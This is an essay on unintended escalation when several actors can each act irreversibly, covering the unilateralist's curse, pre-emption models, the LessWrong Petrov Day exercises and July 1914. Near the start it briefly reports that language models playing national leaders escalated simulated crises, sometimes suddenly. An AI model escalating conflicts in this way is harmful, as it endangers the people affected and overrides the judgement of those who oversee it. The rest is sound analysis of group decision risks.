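# Unintended Escalation When Several Decision-Makers Can Each Act Irreversibly

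## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Unintended escalation occurs when a group of decision-makers ends up in a conflict, or takes a drastic step, that none of them wanted. It is most dangerous when each member can act alone and irreversibly. Nuclear weapons are the best documented case, and AI agents are a newer one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that language models in the role of national leaders have escalated simulated crises, sometimes suddenly. The same problem arises as readily among scientists who each know how to make a dangerous virus as among governments.

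In an invented example, three farming districts, North, East and South, lie along a river in flood. Each has a levee board that has laid explosives in a stretch of bank. A board that fires its charges turns the river onto its neighbours' land and relieves the pressure on its own levees, but it also floods some of its own fields and must pay a large bill for damages. Nobody can close the breach until the river falls, weeks later. Each board reads its own gauge and buys its own forecasts, which the other two never see, but all three can see one another's lamps, trucks and crews from the top of the bank. Water from any breach would reach the other boards' firing lines in about an hour and disable them. As long as the levees hold, all three boards would much prefer that nobody fire.

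Each board is a *controller*, meaning any person, command, state or AI agent able to trigger an action on its own decision. Its charges give it an *irreversible option*, an action whose main effects nobody can undo. The definition is limited to main effects because, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues, time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. He complains that the idea of irreversibility remains poorly defined, and in *Irreversibility* (2010) he offers two readings, one about the value of keeping choices open and one about losses that are unique in kind. A flooded valley fits the first reading, and a destroyed city fits both.

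The *trigger rule* is the number of controllers who must agree before the action happens. On this river it is one. The districts could rewire the charges to require keys from at least two boards, which would be a *quorum rule*, or from all three. *Coupling* is the degree to which one controller's action changes what the others see and do. It would be weaker in fog and stronger on a clear night among boards with a history of quarrels. *Decision time* is the time between a warning and the last moment at which a response is still possible. A board that hears an explosion upstream has about an hour, and in practice less. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's study of American and Russian nuclear risks, measures decision time only from the point when the evidence is strong enough to count as a sign of attack, so any time a board spends making sure is subtracted from the hour.

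### Four kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation monograph, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. Because these thresholds depend on participants' perceptions, one side can cross a threshold without knowing it is there. In 1995, for example, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a strike in Bosnia on purely practical grounds, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the new weapon as a major escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds* also criticizes the popular image of an escalation ladder, because "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing a ladder takes effort, whereas much escalation is more like losing one's footing on a steep slope.

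An actor escalates *deliberately* when it knowingly crosses a threshold and expects to gain by it, as when South fires to save its own land and accepts that the others may fire back. It escalates *inadvertently* when it acts intentionally but neither intends nor foresees the escalation that follows. For example, East sends a crew to inspect its detonators, and North, watching the lamps, fires. Escalation is *accidental* when nobody intended the triggering event, as when lightning sets off East's charges. It is *unauthorised* when someone able to act does so without permission, as when a foreman in East decides that the board has lost its nerve and fires against orders.

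Many writers count unauthorised acts as accidents, as do *Dangerous Thresholds* and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's (SIPRI) *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. This makes some sense from a national leader's point of view, since the leader planned neither. But Wan (2019), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, lists unauthorised use of nuclear weapons separately from accidental use. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, explain that an unauthorised detonation goes against the intentions of the state's authorities, whereas nobody authorises an accidental one. Keeping the two separate seems right, if only because they need different remedies. For example, a lock on the firing box stops a foreman from setting off a blast without permission, but it doesn't stop lightning from setting one off.

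Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation need different remedies. A threat of punishment may deter deliberate escalation, but it cannot deter inadvertent escalation, because the people responsible do not realise that they have a choice to make. Somebody has to tell them where the other side's thresholds lie. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training and clear rules. These remedies can conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* warns that measures to deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely, and that reassurance meant to prevent misunderstandings may tempt an opponent who mistakes it for reluctance to fight.

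Real crises mix these kinds of escalation, and false alarms are hard to classify. A leader who launches missiles because a warning system wrongly reports an attack acts on purpose, but believes the war has already begun. *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that this resembles an accident in some ways. Barrett classifies it as inadvertent, which fits the definition above because the leader neither intended nor foresaw starting a war.

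How often wars begin inadvertently is disputed. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, political scientists have argued for decades about whether mobilisation plans made the states of Europe "sleepwalk" into the First World War. The idea is also politically convenient, which is a reason to be a little wary of its popularity. In *Nuclear Risks*, a report on a meeting of 14 experts from the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024) observe that inadvertent escalation suits those states as a topic. Crisis hotlines and advance notifications address it without requiring anybody to discuss the size of an arsenal.

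### The value of waiting

A board that delays an irreversible action can still take it later, after learning more. Economists call the value of the information gained by such a delay *quasi-option value*, following the definition the OECD gives. It arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) analyzes a two-period case in which acting in the first period leaves no choice in the second. Waiting can then be best even when acting now looks worthwhile.

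Suppose, with invented numbers, that East's loss from firing at dusk is 40, counting lost fields and damages. If East never fires, it loses 100 if the levees fail and nothing if they hold. At dusk the odds are even, so never firing loses 50 on average, and a board that considers only these two courses will fire. But a reliable forecast is due at midnight. If East waits for it, East needs to fire only if the forecast is bad, which happens half the time. Even if the delay raises the loss from firing to 50, waiting loses only 25 on average. Waiting is therefore much better than firing at dusk, even though firing at dusk is better than never firing.

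All this assumes that East will still be able to fire at midnight. If it can't, waiting for the forecast gains it nothing. With these numbers, firing at dusk has the lower expected loss once East puts the chance of a dead firing line above 60 per cent. If the likely cause is a neighbour's breach, which would also flood East and bring the full loss of 100, any chance above 20 per cent is enough. (This assumes that firing first would prevent the neighbour's breach, which it might well not do with an hour's decision time.) Strategists call this pressure "use it or lose it". SIPRI (2026) recalls the Cold War worry that conventional attacks would lead a nuclear state to expect an imminent strike on its leadership, and so to use its weapons while it still could.

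Economists have found this pressure among competing firms too. Grenadier (2002) concludes that competition "drastically erodes" the value of the option to wait. But rivalry can also cause delay. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms that may each invest irreversibly in research. In one kind of equilibrium, one firm invests early and its rival follows. In another, both wait longer than a firm without a competitor would. Whether fear of losing the option outweighs the value of waiting depends on the case.

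### What makes the problem, and what removes it

Three conditions together produce the danger on the river: any one controller can act alone, each has information the others lack, and each reacts to what the others do or seem about to do.

If a breach required all three boards to turn a key, one board's misreading could not cause a flood. East would also have no reason to fire before North, because North could not fire alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one member can act alone, a group acts too often even if every member means well, because the member with the most optimistic view of the action decides for everyone. This is the *unilateralist's curse*. Requiring unanimity creates the opposite error, since the most pessimistic member can then block a breach that the whole valley needs. A shared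 key also binds only those who accept it. A government can require two of its own officers to agree before a launch, but it cannot impose that requirement on a rival's officers.

If the boards pooled their gauges and forecasts, most of their disagreements would disappear. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that some would remain, because people often disagree even when fully informed. Pooling also creates the risk of a *common-cause error*, in which three boards rely on one gauge and are all wrong when it breaks. Their agreement is then very weak evidence that they are right.

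Private information also covers intentions, and openness about them makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, study two players who each choose between an aggressive and a peaceful action. When both know each other's costs and gains, and each prefers peace if the other keeps it, mutual restraint and mutual attack are both stable outcomes. When intentions are private, the peaceful outcome can vanish. A small chance that the other player is an aggressor by nature is enough to make the wariest players attack. This gives slightly less wary players a reason to attack too, and the fear spreads until everyone attacks, unless some players would stay peaceful whatever they expected.

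Suppose, finally, that the boards ignored one another. A mistaken board would still fire, and a group of many boards would still fire too often, as in Bostrom and colleagues' basic model, where the agents never observe each other. But there would be no chain, in which North fires because East did or looked as if it might. The spiral that Baliga and Sjöström describe also needs players who become more inclined to attack when they expect an attack. If expecting a fight makes players back down instead, as in the game of chicken, uncertainty can help keep the peace.

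These conditions can lead to an outcome that nobody wanted in several ways. The more controllers a group has, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the situation badly enough to act. Fear of acting second can push controllers who all prefer peace into striking first. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjostrom, 2004) identifies conditions under which a small chance of facing a hostile opponent makes an arms race certain. Leaders who fear being cut off from their forces may give subordinates the power to act, which the subordinates may then use wrongly. A false alarm can leave a controller only minutes to find out whether an attack is real. A precaution, such as sending a crew to check the detonators, can look from the opposite bank exactly like preparation for a blast.

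## Why more people able to act means more mistaken action

Suppose the three levee boards care only about the valley as a whole, do not fear one another and cannot see what the others are doing. A breach tonight would do the valley somewhat more harm than good, but any board whose forecast is wrong enough will breach a levee anyway. The chance of a mistaken breach then depends on how many boards there are.

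### The model

Bostrom and colleagues express this as a formula. Let V be the true value of an action to everyone concerned, which is negative if the action does net harm. Each of n controllers forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x.

When V is negative, a controller holds back as long as its error is no greater than −V, because its estimate then stays at or below zero. The probability of this is F(−V). Since the errors are independent, the probability that all n controllers hold back is F(−V) multiplied by itself n times. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore

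P = 1 − F(−V)^n

Now suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the action is worth −1, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is about 0.84, so a lone controller acts mistakenly 16 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 40 per cent with three levee boards, 50 per cent with four controllers, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. It rises only because more controllers can act, since each one judges as well as the lone controller does.

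As n grows, P approaches 1. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, prove that the only exception is when errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it. If everybody tends to underrate the action, the risk starts lower, and a few extra decision-makers may even help by offsetting this pessimism, but the risk still grows with n as long as large overestimates remain possible.

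Even a catastrophic action can be misjudged, because the effects of the most drastic actions are often the hardest to estimate. V is measured here relative to the size of the errors in those estimates. At V = −3, at least one of five controllers acts less than 1 per cent of the time, and at least one of a hundred acts about 13 per cent of the time. But an action can do great damage without having so low a V. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. If national estimates of the effects vary by as much as the damage itself, V is only −1, and the chance that at least one country goes ahead is 97 per cent.

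*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning on behalf of AI minds, separates the three assumptions behind the formula: the controllers share their goals, their judgement is fallible, and each decides on its own judgement alone. Real controllers usually also have private interests, which give them another reason to do things that are bad for everyone else. The formula describes the danger that remains even when everyone means well. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner who expected a few rabbits to do little harm, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

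### Highest bidders and lone vetoes

Economists knew a version of this problem from auctions, called the *winner's curse*. When several people bid for something whose value none of them knows exactly, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most, and so tends to pay too much. The winning bidder loses their own money, but a levee board that overestimates the value of a breach and goes ahead with it floods everybody.

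The curse contrasts with the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, in which a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that people's errors are independent and each person is right more often than not. As a group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the truth, while the highest estimate, based on the same information, rises further above it. Under a trigger rule of one, the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts.

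If any one member can block an action, the outcome depends instead on the lowest estimate of its value. Suppose an action is worth +1 and any of five controllers can veto it. By the same arithmetic, the group blocks this good action 58 per cent of the time. If any one of the five could act alone, they would miss it only about once in 10,000 times, because all five would have to underrate it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Many vetoes reflect national interests, but some may come from honest disagreement about what would do good.

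Neither rule is safe in general. But when an action is irreversible, mistakenly vetoing it usually does less harm than mistakenly taking it, as long as the group can still act later.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which decision-makers who mean to serve the common good should make themselves less likely to act alone, or to block action alone, until the group no longer leans towards too much action or too little. They describe several ways to do this.

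The most direct remedy is to share information. If five controllers average their independent estimates of an action worth −1, the average is above zero only about 1 per cent of the time. But controllers may not know who the others are, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. For example, scientists who have found out how to make a virus spread through the air cannot ask the whole field whether to publish the method without revealing it.

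A controller can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by requiring a higher estimated value before it acts. Experienced bidders similarly bid below their own estimates, because they know that winning suggests they overestimated. A controller can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had considered it and decided against it, since its own decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues work out an example in which the true values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is zero for a controller alone, 0.54 when there are two controllers, and 1 when there are four.

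If four controllers all use a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one of them takes an action worth −1 falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent, while the chance that at least one takes an action worth +1 is still about 94 per cent. However, each controller has to know roughly how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be, and trust them to use the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations.

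The remaining approach is for each controller to keep its own opinion but follow a group rule when deciding whether to act. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest member decide, brings the risk back to 16 per cent however large the group is. A majority vote does better, and with five controllers it approves an action worth −1 only 3 per cent of the time. A quorum rule builds such a vote into the trigger. If a vote is impossible, each controller can imagine one and act only if it expects a majority to agree, though people tend to overestimate how many others share their views.

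Groups have sometimes deferred in this way without being legally required to. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. National law is less useful for actions that cross borders. If each country follows its own rules, the country with the most permissive rules makes the decision.

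It is also unclear who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, people who chose not to develop the ability because they thought it harmful lose their say, which tilts the vote towards action. And a country that intends to act whatever the result would still get to bind the others. Bostrom and colleagues leave both problems unresolved.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The model's least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. Controllers read the same newspapers, buy the same sensors and train at the same schools. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a note that information in real cases is rarely independent, and that accounting for this dependence would make the model far more complex.

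A simple extension shows the direction of the effect by splitting each controller's error into a part shared by all controllers and a part of its own, while keeping the error's total size the same. The table gives the probability that a group of five takes an action worth −1.

| Who decides | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member can act | 58% | 41% | 16% |
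| One named member | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1% | 10% | 16% |

When the controllers' errors are correlated, the curse is milder, but the remedies also work less well. At a correlation of 0.5, a majority vote still does better than a single member, which fits the finding, cited by Bostrom and colleagues, that voting can tolerate a certain amount of correlation. But it prevents far fewer mistakes than it would if the five judged independently. In the extreme case of a common-cause error, where all five make identical errors, they perform the same as one controller, and the choice of rule makes no difference.

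In a discussion of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the rationality and AI risk forum LessWrong, one commenter imagines a population in which 90 per cent take their opinions from a single guru. An action the guru favours will look like the will of the majority, although only one person has thought about it. The commenter advises forming opinions independently and acting on them jointly. The table also seems to me to support this advice, since pressure to agree early would destroy the independence that makes a vote useful.

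### Whether people correct for it unaided

The formula assumes that each controller acts on its own estimate. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another LessWrong post, argues that a rational agent would not do this, using a proof adapted from work on jury voting. In its example, each member of a team decides whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each member's private impression of the paper is right, say, 75 per cent of the time.

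Suppose each member of a team of three publishes whenever their impression of the paper is favourable, and one member has a favourable impression. Her choice matters only if neither colleague publishes, which means both had unfavourable impressions. With one favourable impression and two unfavourable ones, the chance that the paper is beneficial is 25 per cent, so she should keep quiet. But if everyone reasons this way and always keeps quiet, she can no longer infer anything from her colleagues' silence, and she should publish after all.

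Members can reduce this risk by randomising. In a team of 15, a member with a favourable impression should publish about 15 per cent of the time. If all 15 followed their impressions, somebody would publish a harmful paper 99 per cent of the time. When they randomise, this falls to about 43 per cent, but they also withhold a beneficial paper about 18 per cent of the time. Overall they are wrong in about 30 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent if one member decided for everyone. Randomising keeps the risk from climbing to certainty, but members would do much better by communicating, since a majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

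People might still do better or worse than either theory predicts. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested this in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. They gave scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, and had members of the public play economic games. Everyone who could impose an event shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it. One real case they have in mind is that of a single research team that synthesised the horsepox virus genome and published the work, although other teams might have held back for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

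Lewis and colleagues found that participants often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. Participants also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so participants imposed too often. The second reduced the excess when only a few people could impose and they knew that the stakes were high.

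The rules of the fifth experiment help show why group size matters. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 simulation of that experiment, describes a group facing two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a prize. The group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member receives a private hint and the probability, from 51 to 100 per cent, that the hint is correct. Members decide in advance how reliable a hint for B must be before they will insist.

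According to the curves Baldava fitted to the experimental data, people in groups of three set an average threshold of about 76 per cent when the prize was one cent, and about 80 per cent when it was a dollar. The best threshold for a group of three is about 75 per cent, so the typical member of a small group was cautious enough. But people hardly raised their thresholds as groups grew, whereas the best threshold for a group of forty is about 96 per cent. If all forty used a threshold of 76 per cent, the group would wrongly open B about 92 per cent of the time when the prize was in A. With a threshold of 96 per cent, this would fall to about 5 per cent. The group would still open B about 96 per cent of the time when B held the prize, because somebody in so large a group almost always gets a very reliable hint.

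These are one modeller's approximations, but they suggest that dislike of responsibility makes people more cautious by a roughly fixed amount, whereas the caution needed depends on how many others can act. Individuals also vary widely around the averages, and because one person can decide the game, the boldest member affects the outcome more than the typical one.

### The case for acting alone

Many admired historical figures acted against the opinion of those around them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* names Ignaz Semmelweis, Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, among others. It argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress, since societies already punish dissenters, people already defer to their groups, and new ideas are already hard to find. Where special caution is justified, as with weapons technology, the post argues that people already understand the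 dangers and that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor.

Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the historical point. Under their principle, Daniel Ellsberg should perhaps not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American policy in Vietnam, because most people with access presumably opposed a leak. In the 2013 version, they admit that Galileo might have had to stop defending the view that the Earth orbits the Sun, and they call this embarrassing for their argument.

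They offer several replies. Successful rebels may simply be easier to remember than unsuccessful ones. Humanity's many rebellions in science may have amounted to one large gamble that happened to turn out well. Or the curse may have done good by offsetting an even stronger habit of deference. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting a habit of deference that still exists, removing the curse alone could make things worse.

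The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, for two reasons. First, the model applies to people who share a goal but differ in their estimates of how well an action would serve it. In many of the examples, such as Tubman and the slaveholders, the parties did not share a goal. Second, many admired acts of defiance could be reversed. If Semmelweis had been wrong about handwashing, hospitals could have stopped doing it.

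With weapons secrets, by contrast, well-meaning individuals have made a difference. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In 1979 staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Both disclosures were irreversible, whether or not they were right.

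A more practical complaint is that people turn the curse into a rule that nobody should act if anybody might object. This gives everyone a veto and replaces a bias toward acting with a bias against it. The losses are easy to overlook because nobody sees the good that a group failed to do. But the principle does not require such a rule, and the four controllers with a threshold of 1 still took most good actions. How strictly to apply the principle should depend on how many others could act and how hard the result would be to undo. Most essays, experiments and business ventures do not need a very strict standard.

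### The Petrov Day exercises

LessWrong has tested on its own members a rule that lets any one person trigger an action. Its users mark 26 September as Petrov Day, after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. In 2019 the site's staff put a red button on the front page and sent personal launch codes to 125 users. Anyone who entered a valid code would take the page down for the rest of the day.

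*Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) reports that 102 logged-in users pressed the button and 18 went on to submit codes, but none of the 18 were among the 125 people who had received real ones. Several submitted a code before finding out what the button did. Two entered a fake code that a real code holder had posted on Facebook. The staff's choice of whom to trust therefore partly explains the restraint of the 125.

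In 2020 the staff more than doubled the number of code holders. Pace and the LessWrong team (2020) announced in *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* that 270 users had codes and that a launch would remove the front page for 24 hours. An outsider using the account name "petrov_day_admin_account" told several users that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within half an hour. One user believed the message and entered a code about seven minutes later, and this time the front page went down. The impostor had also written to two staff members, who would have exposed the trick if they had been awake.

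In 2021 LessWrong ran the exercise jointly with the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good. A hundred users of each site were given codes that could take down the other site. Neither site went down, but Ruby (2021) reports in *Petrov Day Retrospective* that only 70 of the Forum's code holders and 30 of LessWrong's had opened the email, so half of the 200 had not knowingly held back. Ruby, who organised that year's exercise, considered it a failure because some recipients had never wanted to take part.

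That makes one launch in 595 opportunities, counting each code holder once a year. Before the 2021 result was known, a commenter on *Honoring Petrov Day on the EA Forum 2021* (2021) estimated a 40 per cent chance of a launch among 200 holders, based on one launch in 395 opportunities over the first two years. A small individual risk adds up quickly across a group, but one launch is too little data for a reliable rate. The estimate also assumes that all code holders are equally likely to launch, although the staff chose them for reliability. A commenter on *How would you run the Petrov Day game* said the hard part is choosing a hundred people so that none of them will be fooled or want to cause trouble.

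The exercise is also a poor test of the unilateralist's curse. One commenter on the 2019 results pointed out that pressing the button had no public benefit that anyone could overestimate, and suggested that a launch should also trigger a $10,000 donation to charity so that users would face a real dilemma. The stakes were low and temporary, and the site promised to name anyone who brought it down. Some participants, including the user who entered the code in 2020, thought it was only a game. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how officers would behave with real missiles.

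The 2020 launch does show a way for a trigger rule of one to fail that the formula leaves out. An impostor from outside the group deliberately misled a user about what his code would do, and he brought the site down without having overrated the value of doing so. The impostor had to deceive only one of the 270 code holders, rather than persuade a majority or even a typical member.

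## Why fear of acting second leads to acting first

The unilateralist's curse affects even levee boards that have nothing to fear from one another. But a breach by one board would also disable the others' charges, so a board with a good forecast may still fire its own because it expects a neighbour to fire. This is *pre-emption*, striking first because one expects an attack. It can happen even when no board overrates the action, since all three can agree that a breach would be a disaster and still have a reason to fire first.

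### The burglar downstairs

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could become victims of their own expectations about each other. The version in his book on strategy, Schelling (1980), begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder means to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can see this, which gives him a reason to shoot, and the burglar can see that too. Schelling finds the same structure among business partners who could each run off with the joint funds, and among gang members who could each inform on the rest.

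The danger depends on an advantage in going first. If both men were certain to live long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain by hurrying.

Schelling at first found that the fear of being attacked does not grow with each round of "he thinks that I think". Suppose each player has some chance of attacking without good reason, perhaps because it is irrational or because somebody launches by mistake, and both players know both chances. Each can then work out whether the other's chance is high enough to justify an attack. If neither chance is, both players know this and wait. If either chance is high enough, the player facing it attacks in self-defence, and the other foresees this and attacks too. In Schelling's example the limit is 50 per cent. A 20 per cent chance on each side changes nobody's choice, but if one side's chance rises to 80 per cent, both attack at once.

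The spiral returns when fear directly affects how likely people are to attack, rather than being something they weigh when deciding whether to attack. A householder confronting a burglar is frightened, and his finger tightens on the trigger. The burglar notices and grows more nervous, which the householder notices in turn. A cabinet can behave the same way if its members would vote to attack at different levels of fear and the result depends partly on who attends.

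Warning systems produce the same effect even among calm and rational people. Any system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and with a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will accept weaker evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. This puts its rival in greater danger, so the rival starts to accept weaker evidence too. Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but together they leave both sides less safe. Schelling notes that the two could agree to make their systems less sensitive, but neither could easily check that the other had complied, because sensitivity depends partly on how long people would wait for confirmation in an emergency.

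Schelling's analysis also implies that a player can gain by making itself less able to surprise its rival. He imagines two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they cannot do business. For the same reason, he favoured weapons that could survive an attack and punish the attacker over weapons suited to destroying the other side's forces.

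### One rival and five

Even a small fear of acting second can lead a state to strike first. The table illustrates this with invented payoffs for a state that, like its rival, must decide whether to strike or wait.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0 | −100 |
| State strikes | −10 | −60 |

Even a successful surprise attack leaves the state 10 worse off than peace, so it would wait if it were sure that the rival would wait too. But if the rival is going to strike, striking as well saves the state 40. Striking is therefore better once the probability of an attack exceeds 20 per cent, the point at which the expected loss from striking needlessly (0.8 × 10) equals the expected loss from waiting mistakenly (0.2 × 40).

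Suppose the state puts the chance of an attack at 4.5 per cent. Waiting then loses 4.5 on average and striking loses about 12.3, so the state waits. Now give it five such rivals, each with an independent 4.5 per cent chance of attacking. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.955^5, or about 21 per cent. Waiting loses about 20.6 on average and striking about 20.3, so the state strikes. (This assumes that one attack does as much harm as several, and that the state can disable all five rivals at once for the same cost of 10.)

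No individual rival has become more hostile, and the 4.5 per cent might not reflect hostility, since it could be the chance of a false alarm or a disobedient officer. If all six states are in the same position, each now has a reason to strike and knows that the others do too, so 4.5 per cent is no longer a realistic estimate for any of them. Adding controllers therefore makes it more likely that somebody acts by mistake, as in the unilateralist's curse, and gives everybody else more reason to act before that happens.

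The numbers also show why Schelling wanted forces that could survive an attack. If better protection cut the loss from being struck while waiting from 100 to 65, the state would lose only 5 more by mistakenly waiting than by striking. It would then hold back until the chance of an attack reached about 67 per cent, far above the combined chance from five rivals at 4.5 per cent each.

### How private doubts spread

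Schelling's calculating players knew each other's chances of attacking, but governments usually have to guess. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each player knows its own loss from attacking but not the other's. An example with invented numbers shows how far fear can spread under this uncertainty. Suppose a player who waits while the other attacks loses 100, and a player who attacks while the other waits gains 5, minus its own loss from attacking. Each player's loss from attacking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90.

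Players with a cost below 5, about 6 per cent of possible players, attack whatever they expect the other player to do, because they gain by attacking even a peaceful one. A player with a cost of 10 would prefer peace, but a 6 per cent chance of losing 100 is just enough to make it attack. Everyone with a cost up to about 10 therefore attacks, which raises the share of attackers to 11 per cent. That higher risk leads everyone with a cost up to about 16 to attack, and so on. By the thirteenth round of this reasoning, all players attack, although 94 per cent of them would have kept the peace if they had been sure that the other player would.

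If costs range up to 120 instead, one player in six would not attack even if certain of being attacked. The spread then stops early, and only a fifth of players end up attacking. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjostrom show that the spread can also stop when players with low costs are rare, because a wary player is then unlikely to meet one. The spread also requires doubt about both sides' costs. If everyone knows one side's costs, peace can usually survive even though the other's remain private. This suggests that a government might calm a rivalry by being open about its own costs, without waiting for its rival to do the same.

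Talking can also help, surprisingly, even though every player, however aggressive, wants the other to believe it is peaceful. In Baliga and Sjostrom's solution, the most peaceful and most aggressive players both send a friendly message. Players in between send a hostile one because they most want to know what the other will do. Two hostile messages lead to peace, since true aggressors never send them, and a mixed pair leads to conflict. After two friendly messages, the peaceful players hold back despite the risk that the other is an aggressor. The in-between players, who would have spread the fear of aggressors to everyone else, are no longer in this group. If true aggressors are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. But Baliga and Sjostrom warn that talk cannot solve the problem if the fear comes from an unreliable warning system, or if striking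 first is attractive even against a peaceful opponent.

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) distinguishes two motives for attacking. The *predatory* motive is what a player gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, and the *pre-emptive* motive is the loss it avoids by attacking an aggressive one. In the paper's model, two armed groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack. If both know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last as long as neither would gain by breaking it. The pre-emptive motive also matters when the groups' estimates of that value differ, however slightly.

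Peace between equally strong groups lasts if a group loses more by attacking a peaceful opponent than it saves by attacking an aggressive one. The states in the illustration fail this test, because they would lose 10 by attacking a peaceful opponent and save 40 by attacking an aggressive one. Equivalently, peace lasts if a state that thinks an attack is as likely as not would do better to wait. Here, such a state would lose 50 on average by waiting and only 35 by striking. Peace between these states is therefore possible when they understand each other perfectly, but even slight private doubt is enough to end it.

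More weapons weaken the motive for predatory attacks by making war worse for the attacker, but they can strengthen the motive for pre-emptive attacks by making it worse to be caught by surprise. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that moderately destructive weapons, such as semi-automatic guns, can make peace less stable, while extremely destructive ones usually deter attacks. Unequal strength can sometimes help, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side has little to gain by striking first. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive.

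Expecting an attack can also make a player back down, as in the game of chicken. According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), this happens unless the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large. In these models, fear of attack therefore leads to attack only under certain conditions, and the models do not show how often those conditions occur.

### July 1914

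The outbreak of the First World War is the classic case. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it a month later. Russia supported Serbia, Germany supported Austria-Hungary, and France was Russia's ally. Within a week of the declaration, all five countries were at war.

To mobilise, a country called up its reservists and sent them to the frontier by rail, on timetables its general staff had spent years preparing. Most of the powers could still wait after mobilising. A Russian or Austrian army could stand at the border while diplomats talked, and France kept its troops about ten kilometres back from the German frontier to avoid incidents. But Germany's mobilisation led directly to an invasion, because its plan required troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège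 within days. As Baliga and Sjöström recount, Germany meant to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise, to avoid fighting on two fronts. Each day Germany waited while Russia mobilised made the plan less likely to work.

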